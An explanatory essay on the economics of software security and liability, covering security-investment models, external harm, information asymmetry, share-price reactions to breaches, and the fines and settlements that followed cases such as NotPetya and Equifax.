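# Would liability for software defects change the incentives to secure code written by AI and code attacked with AI?

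## Why a firm may spend too little on securing its software

Software liability is the legal responsibility of software producers for harm caused by defects in their products. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades over whether software makers should bear more of it. AI has intensified the debate because AI models now write a large share of new code and attackers use them to search existing code for weaknesses. The debate starts from the older question of why a competent, profit-seeking firm would sell software that it could have made more secure.

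Suppose a software maker sells online booking software and runs it on its own servers. Its business customers are the hotels and clinics that pay to use the product. The customers' users are the guests and patients who type their names, card numbers and appointments into it. Most of these users have never heard of the maker and have no contract with it. The attacker is anyone who tries to get at the data or stop the system, whether for money or on behalf of a state.

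A bug is an error that makes software behave in a way its maker did not intend. Many bugs are only a nuisance, such as one that opens a calendar on the wrong month. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to steal, alter or block access to data or systems, such as a search box that shows the whole customer list to anyone who types a certain string of characters. A breach is an incident in which an outsider gains unauthorised access to an organisation's data or systems. A breach can also start with a stolen password, and many vulnerabilities never lead to a breach.

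Two standards of liability recur in the debate. Under negligence, the booking firm pays for the harm from a breach only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by ignoring a vulnerability that a tester had reported. Under strict liability, it pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care.

### How much security is worth buying

Security costs money, and no amount of spending makes a breach impossible, so a firm has to decide when to stop. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard account of that decision. It uses three numbers: the chance t of an attack, the chance v that the attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security, and the sum λ that the firm loses if the attack succeeds. (The paper calls v the "vulnerability" of the information, meaning a probability and not a bug.) It treats t, which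 AI-run attacks would raise, as beyond the firm's control and combines it with λ as L = tλ. The expected loss with no extra spending is then vL.

The firm now spends z dollars, and the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar lowers this chance, that each lowers it by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm's net gain from spending z is

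[v − S(z, v)]L − z,

which is the expected loss it avoids, less what it paid. The gain is largest where

−S_z(z, v) · L = 1.

Here S_z is the rate at which the chance of a successful attack changes as spending rises, so the left side is the expected loss that one more dollar prevents. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, because any spending beyond that point costs more than it saves.

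The model's best-known result is that the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. This holds for both families of breach function that Gordon and Loeb examined, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how productive the spending is. In the simplest case, the first family with β = 1, the best spend is (√(αvL) − 1)/α. As a share of the expected loss, this is (√x − 1)/x, where x = αvL, and it peaks at one quarter when x = 4. The share is small when there is little to lose because hardly any spending pays. It is also small when there is a great deal to lose, because the early dollars remove most of the risk and removing the rest soon costs more than it is worth.

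The 37% figure has long been used as a rule of thumb, but it depends on several conditions. The breach function has to belong to one of those families, or one close to them. The firm must be risk-neutral, so that it regards a certain cost of $100,000 and a 5% chance of losing $2 million as equally bad; a more cautious firm would spend more. The loss must be finite and not catastrophic, and Gordon and Loeb exclude national and public assets. Spending must also come in small increments with no fixed cost. If the only available fix is a $180,000 rebuild that eliminates an expected loss of $200,000, buying it is worthwhile, and the firm spends 90% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every smooth breach function that meets their basic assumptions, and theorists have since shown that if one of the model's conditions is relaxed, the best level of spending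 can reach 100% of the expected loss.

Under the second family of functions, very vulnerable systems are so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on them. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, Gordon and Loeb calculate that the best spend is zero when v is below about 10% or above about 70%.

### Whether precautions work

The argument that firms spend too little on security assumes that spending more lowers the chance of a breach, but raw data often suggest the opposite. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020–21. It asked firms which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had to handle a cyberattack in the past year. Firms with more precautions reported more attacks.

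Firms probably buy more protection after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks (in which an attacker locks up data and demands payment) in 2019 or 2020 with firms of similar size in the same industries that had disclosed none. In 2018, the security products of both groups covered an average of about 1.5 of the five functions in a standard US government framework, which are to identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. By 2022, the victims covered 2.42 functions and the others 1.93. Comparing the groups only in 2022 could therefore give the false impression that security products increase the risk of ransomware.

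To get round the problem, Gandal and colleagues needed a way to separate careful firms from careless ones before the attacks they were studying. In June 2017, Israel's National Cyber Directorate had issued more than 140 pages of guidance on how firms should defend themselves. Of the 993 surveyed firms that knew of the guidance, 384 said they had implemented it in full. The researchers took full implementation as a sign that a firm was already vigilant before the period the survey asked about. They estimated the effect of precautions from that difference alone, using full implementation as what economists call an instrument.

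The estimate then changed sign. For the riskiest firms, which were large, had high revenues, sold online and used cloud services, adopting six basic precautions cut the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six were a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supported, and encryption. Only 37% of the firms had adopted all six.

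The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Firms that work through a long government manual probably differ from other firms in ways the survey missed, such as better staff or more attentive managers, and the estimated effect of the precautions includes the effect of those differences. An "incident" in the survey also includes attempts that failed, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled one reported any harm. The estimates also depend on how the analysis is set up. An earlier draft, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), tested four precautions and found a fall from 69% to 21% for large firms with little internet presence, and from 94% to 70% for the firms most at risk.

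None of this shows a firm where it stands on its own curve, and few firms try to find out. The 2022 draft cites interviews with 40 executives in charge of cybersecurity, whose companies generally did not calculate what a precaution would save them, but adopted a published framework and worked through its list. The Gordon–Loeb model is better read as describing what a well-informed firm would do than how firms set their budgets.

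### Harm that falls on other people

A well-informed firm can still spend too little, because the L in its sums is only its own loss. Put numbers on the booking firm. Suppose that when it spends z dollars a year on security, its yearly chance of a breach is

0.1/(1 + z/50,000).

If the firm spends nothing on security, the chance of a breach is 10%, and spending $50,000 a year halves it. This is the simplest Gordon–Loeb function, with α = 1/50,000. A breach does $18 million of harm. The firm bears $2 million, through repairs, refunds, lost customers and a lower share price. The other $16 million falls on the hotels and clinics and on their guests and patients. Economists call this external harm, meaning loss from an attack that falls on people other than the firm making the security decision.

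With no security spending, the firm's expected loss is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. Once it has spent z dollars, the next dollar reduces that loss by 4/(1 + z/50,000)² dollars, which equals one dollar when z is $50,000. If everyone's losses are counted, the expected loss with no spending is $1.8 million, and the next dollar reduces it by 36/(1 + z/50,000)² dollars, which equals one dollar when z is $250,000. Each cost in the table is the security spending plus the expected loss from a breach.

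| Yearly security spending | Chance of a breach | Yearly cost to the firm | Yearly cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| $50,000 | 5% | $150,000 | $950,000 |
| $100,000 | 3.33% | $166,667 | $700,000 |
| $250,000 | 1.67% | $283,333 | $550,000 |
| $400,000 | 1.11% | $422,222 | $600,000 |

So the firm spends $50,000, and a breach happens on average once in 20 years, rather than once in 60 as it would at $250,000. The next dollar it spends would reduce its own expected loss by one dollar and everyone's combined expected loss by nine. Spending $250,000 instead would leave the firm $133,333 a year worse off and the others $533,333 a year better off. The firm is right, for its own purposes, to stop at $50,000, which is 25% of its own expected loss and the most that this breach function can ever justify. That amount is less than 3% of everyone's combined expected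 loss.

With this function, the breach chance that a firm settles for is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss it bears, so a firm that bears a ninth of the harm accepts three times the breach chance that would be best for everyone. Making the firm pay for the other eight ninths would push its spending towards $250,000, the best level for everyone, to the extent that it actually had to pay. Even at that level, the yearly chance of a breach is 1.67% and the expected harm is $300,000, because reducing the harm further would cost more than it saved.

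Economists widely accept that a firm may spend too little on security when others bear part of the harm. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that external harm may produce "rational underinvestment in cybersecurity by the private sector". *Information Security and Externalities*, published on Schneier on Security, lists a vendor's own costs from insecure software as patches, some bad press and perhaps lost sales. The list does not include what buyers spend on defending themselves. Customers and ordinary users also pass harm on to others. The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers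 against Amazon or Microsoft.

The $16 million is an invented figure. Real ones are scarce because victims seldom know which breach caused which loss. The NotPetya attack gave economists an unusually clear view of such losses. Russian military intelligence released it on 27 June 2017 to cripple organisations in Ukraine. It resembled ransomware, but its makers had not kept track of the codes needed to unlock the data. It entered through a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting, and spread through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies into their networks around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs, and the drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines.

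Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, which together reported $1.8 billion in costs. They then used a database of commercial relationships to find 233 customers of the eight, and compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of unconnected firms in the same country, industry and size band. After NotPetya, the customers' operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of the typical firm's profitability. The customers' lost profit totalled $7.3 billion, four times the costs the eight companies reported. The drop was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. The study found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers.

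On these figures the eight companies bore about a fifth of the measured loss, which makes the booking firm's ninth seem more plausible. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from barely above zero to around 2.5 points of assets. If some of the unconnected firms picked up business that the affected customers lost, part of the $7.3 billion was a transfer between companies and not a loss to the economy. Affected customers were also more likely to drop the supplier that was hit, so some of the harm came back to the suppliers. But the count leaves out companies and public bodies in Ukraine, where the attack did most of its damage, so it understates the total loss. The firm that made M.E.Doc, the software that let the attackers in, bore none of the $9.1 billion.

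### What buyers cannot see

Hotels could give a booking software firm a reason to spend more on security by paying more for safer software, if they could identify it. Suppose the firm has 1,000 customers, who bear all of the external harm. Raising its security spending from $50,000 to $250,000 would save each customer about $533 a year in expected harm, and the firm would need only about $133 more from each to break even. A price increase between those amounts would benefit both sides. But a hotel manager cannot distinguish a system with a 1.67% chance of a breach from one with a 5% chance, and a seller can promise better security without providing it.

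The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970 using the example of used cars, and Anderson applied it to information security. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Anderson used this to explain why bad security products drive out good ones even where sellers compete. Ordinary software fits the same pattern. A maker that spends another $200,000 a year on security cannot charge for it, while a rival that skips the expense can charge less or add a feature that buyers can see.

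The usual remedy is to have an expert inspect the goods. Anderson sharply criticized how this had worked for security products under the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. The seller chose and paid the laboratory, so sellers looked for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the approach satisfactory in none of them. Managers at large companies also had a reason to buy mediocre products from famous names, because they were less likely to be fired when those products failed.

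Akerlof's argument assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) holds that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers, which makes the field a market for silver bullets rather than lemons. It also cites Forrester research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective although the number and cost of incidents varied widely, but concedes that this does not help to decide between the two views. The objection has some force for firewalls and virus scanners, whose worth depends on what attackers do next. It has less force for the booking firm, which knows whether it paid anyone to test its code. Either way, the effect on prices is much the same, since a buyer who cannot recognise quality will not pay for it.

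Even if buyers had perfect information about security, software firms would still spend too little on it, because hotel guests and clinic patients do not choose the booking software. Their losses affect its price only if the hotel or clinic cares enough about them to pay more for secure software.

### Shipping first and patching later

A firm may also neglect security in order to reach the market first. In many software markets, a product is worth more to each user the more people use it, and switching to a rival later is costly, so the first firm to arrive may keep the market. Anderson used this to explain what people called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which he thought perfectly rational. Security also slows down the outside developers whose programs make a platform attractive, so the platform's owner has a reason to leave it out of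 early versions and add it once switching is costly for customers.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm's choice of when to release its software. A patch is a correction that the maker sends out after sale. Writing one costs the same whether the product has a thousand users or ten million, and sending out another copy costs almost nothing, whereas a car maker pays for every car it recalls. A larger market therefore makes it more attractive for a software maker to release a product early, with more bugs, and repair it afterwards. A firm that is good at patching can release earlier still. In the model in the published version (2006), a software monopolist ships more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods at similar cost, but also invests more in support after the sale.

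In this model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because buyers who are waiting could already be using the flawed version. The model therefore does not quite show that software makers ship too soon, though people often cite it as proof of that. When there are two competitors, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invests more in patching. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time a maker takes to patch a flaw is related to how many other makers share that flaw, including ones outside its own market.

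Releasing software early and repairing it later may suit everyone when the defect is an ordinary bug. A hotel may get its booking system in March instead of September and put up with a faulty calendar until May. Early release is harder to justify when the defect is a vulnerability, because the people harmed may be guests who gained nothing from the earlier date. A repair also works only if customers install it. One of the tools in the NotPetya malware was EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked. It relied on a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but many companies had not installed the patch, reportedly because they feared that updates would interfere with their other software. Patched computers were not safe either, since NotPetya could collect passwords from an unpatched machine and use them to enter patched ones on the same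 network.

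## How share prices react to a breach

The fall in a listed company's share price after a breach is a rough estimate of the company's own loss, which is the loss a firm weighs in the Gordon–Loeb model. Investors who expect repair bills, fines, lawsuits or lost customers will pay less for the shares, so the price falls long before the bills arrive. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb co-wrote the first study of how share prices react to breaches, published in 2003. It found a clear fall only where outsiders had reached confidential data.

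### How an event study works

An event study estimates an announcement's effect on a share price by comparing the actual return, which is the percentage change in the price over a day, with the return expected without the announcement. Suppose the booking firm is listed, its shares are worth $250 million in total, and it announces a breach on a Tuesday.

Researchers start with how the shares normally behave. They take a stretch of trading days before the breach, often 120, and fit a line that relates the firm's daily return to the market's:

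expected return = α + β × market return.

Suppose the fit gives α = 0 and β = 1.2, so the firm's shares tend to move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. The abnormal return on any day is the actual return minus the expected return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over an event window of a few days around the announcement, in this case Monday to Wednesday.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
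|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Tuesday (announcement) | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| Wednesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.2% | +0.4% |
| Total | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.0% | −0.8% |

The total in the last column is the cumulative abnormal return. The shares fell by 2%, but the state of the market explains 1.2 points of that, which leaves 0.8% for the breach. For a firm worth $250 million, that is $2 million, the same loss the firm bore in the earlier example.

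One firm's result is very weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, collected 776 reports of attacks on American companies. The three-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 3.8%, nearly five times the size of the booking firm's fall. Averaging across firms divides this noise by the square root of the number of firms, so a study needs about 87 announcements for an average of −0.8% to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With 44, the average would have to reach about −1.1%.

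Wrong dates make a real effect look smaller. If a rumour moved the price a week before the date in the researcher's database, the fall lies outside the period the study measures, which then shows only ordinary trading. If half the dates in a sample are wrong, a true average fall of 0.8% will appear as roughly 0.4%.

Other news in the window causes a different error. If the booking firm had also reported strong sales on the Tuesday, and that had lifted its shares by 1%, the cumulative abnormal return would have been +0.2%, as if investors had welcomed the breach. Companies can produce this effect by releasing good news when they disclose a breach. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures* covers American breaches from 2005 to 2014 and finds an average fall of 0.27%. Each piece of good news that a company released on the day of the disclosure, beyond its usual number, was associated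 with a return 0.47 percentage points higher.

### What the studies found

Early studies found larger falls in share prices after a breach than most later studies did. *Regulation of data breach publication*, which surveys earlier work, reports that across 66 breaches between 1996 and 2001, companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days.

Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, 2020) studied attacks in which outsiders hacked American companies and took personal data, and checked each announcement date by hand against newswires. Richardson, Smith and Watson (*Much Ado about Nothing*, 2019) used a much larger set of disclosures from 417 companies and compared each company with similar ones instead of with a market index. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (*The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company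 Value in European Markets*, 2021) gathered their cases from security blogs and a public incident database because Europe had no comprehensive register of breaches. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues (*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*) filtered more than 100,000 news headlines down to 167 incidents at North American companies.

| Study | Announcements | Window | Average abnormal return |
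|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 attacks, 2005–2017 | Three days | −0.84% |
| Richardson and colleagues | 827 disclosures | A few days | A fall of less than 0.3% |
| Ford and colleagues | 44 breaches, 2017–2019 | Three days | +0.1%, not significant |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 news reports, 2012–2022 | Three days | −0.30% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents, 2012–2022 | Three days | About −0.8%, not significant after correction |

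The type of data accounts for some of the spread. In the sample of Kamiya and colleagues, the average reaction was −1.09% for the 118 attacks that exposed financial information, such as card or social security numbers, and −0.23% for the other 47. The difference is not statistically significant over three days but is weakly significant over five.

The estimated loss also depends on which companies the victim is compared with. Kamiya and colleagues found that the shares of a victim's competitors fell too, by an average of 0.37% over the same three days. A researcher who compares the victim with similar companies may be including those competitors, and would then subtract their fall as though it were normal. This would make the estimate of Richardson and colleagues too low, but correcting for it could not turn a loss of 0.3% into one of 2%.

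Samples also differ in how many of the attacks were news to investors. Of the 776 reports that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali collected, 584 concerned companies that had been attacked before. The average price reaction was −0.14% for these repeat attacks, too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.79% for first attacks. Kamiya and colleagues, by contrast, found that shares fell further for companies attacked twice within a year.

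Maréchal and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. The usual significance test assumes that prices are no more volatile around the announcement than before it, and that companies' abnormal returns are independent of one another. Neither is a safe assumption when attacks cluster in the same industries and news of an attack unsettles the whole market. Their average abnormal return is significant or nearly so under the usual test, but far from significant after correcting for both problems. The best estimate is still about −0.8%, but the true effect could be zero. Data breaches were the only type of incident with a detectable effect, of about −1.3%, and even that was only marginally significant.

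Averages can also hide rare disasters, which matter to a manager who cares about the company's survival. Ford and colleagues began with 45 European breaches and dropped one, the attack on the currency-exchange company Travelex on 31 December 2019, for which they recorded an abnormal return of −75% over three days. Travelex later went into administration and blamed both the attack and the pandemic. Dropping an outlier is normal practice, and the pandemic made this one hard to interpret, but including it would have changed the average return from +0.1% to about −1.6%.

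Pooled results from 63 event studies, covering 20,936 announcements, show a statistically significant fall in share prices. The size of the fall varies with the type of breach, the period, the country and the size of the company. Pooling addresses the problem of small samples, but it does not correct errors that the studies share, such as wrong dates. Journals may also be more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

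Newer American research uses better data on dates. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began requiring listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents promptly in a public filing. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (Bell, 2026) found that companies now disclose breaches far sooner after discovering them, and that investors react more strongly to these filings than to other disclosures, even after accounting for the incident's severity.

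Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 such filings by 36 companies and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% over about a week. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. These figures are not adjusted for market movements, so they are not comparable with those in the table. The sample is also small, because many companies report under a voluntary heading instead. Greenberg Traurig (2025), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, counted 26 companies that had used the voluntary heading since April 2024 and 15 that had used the mandatory one. But the difference between small and large companies is consistent with Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's finding that, when widely read media reported an attack, smaller companies lost 0.79% and larger ones almost nothing.

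### Attacks that companies keep quiet

Event studies can cover only attacks that become public, and managers have reasons to hide the serious ones. In American data from before the SEC's rule, shares fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that the company had kept secret, compared with 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed themselves. These figures imply that managers tended to disclose an attack only once investors already thought it about 40% likely.

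Some of the 3.6% is probably a penalty for concealment. Gatzlaff and McCullough, in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth*, studied 77 breaches from 2004 to 2006 and found that investors punished companies that were less forthcoming about the details. But the attacks that companies withheld also seem to have been worse, so studies of voluntary disclosures understate what a serious attack costs.

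If disclosing an attack lowers the share price by 0.7% and being exposed lowers it by 3.6%, a manager who cares only about the share price does better to say nothing when the chance of exposure is below about one in five. The threshold is higher for a serious attack, because disclosing it would cost more than 0.7%, though laws that require notification add penalties for staying silent. If an attack stays secret, shareholders pay only for the repairs, and other companies get no warning.

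### A loss of $104 billion

In one table, Kamiya and colleagues compare the fall in companies' market value with the direct costs the companies reported, both in millions of dollars.

| | 21 attacks with cost data | All 75 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in market value | 24,159 | 104,070 |
| Investigation and repair | 535.5 | 535.5 |
| Other costs | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| Legal penalties | 613.3 | 613.3 |
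| Regulators' penalties | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Direct costs as a share of the fall | 4.9% | 1.1% |

On the face of it, shareholders lost $104 billion while the attacks cost the companies about $1.2 billion. That would mean investors impose a penalty almost 90 times as large as those costs, and regulators add almost nothing to it.

The costs are the same in both columns because the study had cost data for only 21 of the attacks and counts the other 54 as costing nothing. For the 21 alone, direct costs come to about 5% of the fall in market value. Even this may be too low, since *Quantifying the Multidimensional Impact of Cyber Attacks in Digital Financial Services* lists underestimated direct costs as a limitation. The data also stop in 2017, before Europe's current data-protection fines began, and some penalties arrive years after an attack.

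A bigger problem with the $104 billion total is that it counts only the 75 attacks after which the share price fell, either on disclosure or on later news about the attack. If attacks had no effect on share prices and ten companies worth $50 billion each suffered one, ordinary trading over any three days might still raise five of the share prices by 2% and lower the other five by 2%. Counting only the five that fell would give a loss of $5 billion, when the true effect was zero. The average loss across the 75 attacks was about $1.4 billion. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, put the average loss across all attacks in its sample at $439 million.

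Selection does not explain the whole excess, because a share price can reasonably fall by more than the direct costs. Customers and investors may learn from an attack that the company was easier to break into than they had believed. Investors then expect lower sales and further attacks, and the company has to spend more on defence. Kamiya and colleagues found some sign of this. Where attackers took financial data, the victim's sales growth over the following years was about three percentage points lower than that of similar companies, and its credit rating fell by about a third of a notch. So investors probably do lower the share price by more than the direct costs, but the 99% "excess" in the table is not a reliable measure of the difference.

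### The maker of the flawed software

Nearly all these studies measure the share price of the organisation that lost the data, which often did not write the faulty code. In 2017 attackers entered the credit-reporting company Equifax through a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a free program maintained by a non-profit foundation, which has no shares. Two months after the announcement, Equifax's shares were almost a quarter lower than before, according to Kamiya and colleagues. Equifax was mostly to blame, since a patch had been available for months and it had not installed it. Where no patch exists, a fall in the customer's share price puts little pressure on the software maker.

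*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), by Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal, measures how a software maker's share price reacts when a vulnerability in its product is announced. Using reports from newspapers and from an American body that coordinates responses to security flaws, they found that the maker lost about 0.6% of its market value on average. The loss was greater for severe flaws, for small makers and for makers in competitive markets. It was also greater when no patch was ready at the time of the announcement, which gives makers a reason to fix flaws quickly once someone finds them. The fall in price gives them less reason to avoid flaws in the first place, because newspapers report only a few of the vulnerabilities that come to light and investors probably do not react to the rest.

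The largest recent case involved a bug and no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and airlines, banks and hospitals had to suspend services. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

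CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11% that day and by about 13% on the next trading day, which reduced its market value by roughly $19 billion. By early August they were more than a third below their level before the outage, partly because share prices fell around the world. In November they were back at their pre-outage level, but the American market had risen by about 8% since July, so CrowdStrike's shareholders were still behind where they would probably have been without the outage. An event study with a window of a few days would therefore overstate the lasting loss, and a comparison of the July and November prices would show none.

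CrowdStrike's share price plausibly recovered because switching costs discourage customers from changing software. The company reported that it kept about 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers in the quarter after the outage, and investors seem to have decided that the lawsuits would not ruin it. Its market value first fell by several times its customers' estimated losses and then regained nearly all of that, while the customers' losses stayed the same.

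### Announcements of fines

Share prices may also react when a regulator fines a company. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, by Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, examined 25 fines announced in 2019 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. The companies' shares fell by an average of almost 1% by the third day after the announcement, but the effect had disappeared by the tenth day.

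The average fine was about €17 million and the average loss of market value about €1.2 billion. The paper puts the loss at nearly 29,000 times the fine, but its own two averages give a ratio of about 70. The larger number may be an average of the ratios for individual fines, which a tiny fine on a huge company would inflate. The total is dominated by Google's parent company, Alphabet, which lost €19 billion in market value after a fine of €50 million. That fine concerned how Google informed users and obtained their consent, not a breach, and a company of Alphabet's size can gain or lose €19 billion in a few days for unrelated reasons. The safest reading is that a fine brings bad publicity as well as the financial penalty, and that investors soon stop caring.

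### What the losses mean for incentives

For a company worth $50 billion, a 0.8% fall in share price is a loss of $400 million. If the company has a 2% chance of a breach each year, its expected loss is $8 million a year, and a measure that halves the chance is worth up to $4 million a year to its shareholders. If the true fall is 0.3%, the same measure is worth up to $1.5 million a year. These are modest sums for a company of that size, but the disagreement between the studies still matters when setting a security budget.

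Richardson and colleagues think the incentive is too weak. They expect companies to change their spending only if breaches become much more expensive or regulators force them to. In an article about the study, Richardson quotes Jason Spaltro, then a security executive at Sony: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss". The booking firm stopped spending at $50,000 for the same reason.

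There is some evidence that companies respond more than these sums suggest. Kamiya and colleagues found that after an attack that exposed financial data, boards were 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk explicitly, and the bonus fell by five percentage points as a share of the chief executive's pay. Total pay did not change measurably. Investors may also reward precautions. Ford (2023), in *On the Economic Impact of Information Security Announcements*, studied 37 appointments of security chiefs and similar executives and found that share prices rose by about 0.8% around the news. But investors can easily see an appointment, whereas they are no better placed than customers to judge whether the code is secure.

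Managers have more reason to care about a loss the longer it lasts. If the price rebounds within weeks, the loss falls mainly on shareholders who sold in between, and a chief executive who holds shares for years is hardly affected. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali could no longer detect an effect over 11 or 21 days. Maréchal and colleagues found that prices stopped falling after about three days but did not really recover. Estimates of the loss over a full year range from 3.5% to 15–18%, and the higher figure comes from a study summarised in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025). These long-run estimates are less reliable than the short-run ones because so much else happens to a company in a year.

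Most software makers have no listed shares. The firm behind M.E.Doc, the accounting program through which NotPetya spread, was a small private business. The only pressures on such firms are lost customers, fines and lawsuits, and none of the studies measures how strong these are.

Even a perfect estimate of the fall in a share price would leave out external harm. Investors care about the exposure of a patient's records only so far as it will cost the company money. The attacks that exposed data such as medical records, emails and driving-licence details lowered share prices by an average of just 0.23%, though such exposure can do lasting damage to the people concerned. Maréchal and colleagues found falls of about 7% after data breaches at healthcare companies, but on few cases and with weak statistical support. If the law made companies pay more of the losses of people whose data is exposed,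 investors would expect larger bills, and share prices would fall further after a breach.

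## Fines, lawsuits and the barriers to suing software makers

Organisations that lose other people's data usually pay for it, but seldom enough to threaten the business. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) covers more than 12,000 incidents. A typical incident cost the organisation less than $200,000, about as much as it spent on IT security in a year and about 0.4% of its annual revenue. The median data breach cost $170,000, but a few very large breaches raised the mean to $5.87 million.

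The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, estimated in its 2025 *Information Risk Insights Study* that the median loss from an incident grew from about $190,000 in 2008 to almost $3 million in 2024. Both estimates cover only incidents whose costs became known, which are probably the more expensive ones.

Rare, very large losses can be a thousand times the median. In February 2024 a ransomware gang shut down Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. Its owner, the insurer UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion, mostly for restoring services and lost business. That was only 0.8% of UnitedHealth's revenue.

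### What reaches the victims

Equifax is the best-known case of a company paying heavily for a breach. In July 2019 it agreed with federal and state authorities to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, over the exposure of about 147 million people's data. Up to $425 million was for consumers, or about $2.90 for each person affected. Those who already had credit monitoring could claim $125 in cash instead of free monitoring, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough for 248,000 people. Millions applied, and some received little more than $5. The settlement also required Equifax to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years, which may have done more for security than the payments did.

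Few other payments are comparable in size. The table sets Equifax's beside three recent European fines for breaches.

| Company and year of payment or fine | Amount | People or accounts exposed | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2019 | $575–700 million | 147 million | 16–20% |
| Meta, 2024 | €251 million | 29 million | 0.16% |
| Capita, 2025 | £14 million | 6.6 million | 0.6% |
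| Free, 2026 | €42 million | 24 million | 0.4% (of its parent group's) |

The Irish regulator fined Meta over flaws that let attackers into Facebook accounts in 2018. The fine came six years later and equalled about 14 hours of Meta's revenue. The British regulator had first proposed to fine Capita, an outsourcing company, £45 million. Free is a French telecoms operator.

The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, or 2% for breaking the duty to keep data secure, so all three fines were far below the legal limit. Very large GDPR fines have mostly been for violations other than weak security. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in 2025, mainly for transfers to China. A company that judges by these fines could easily overestimate what weak security will cost it.

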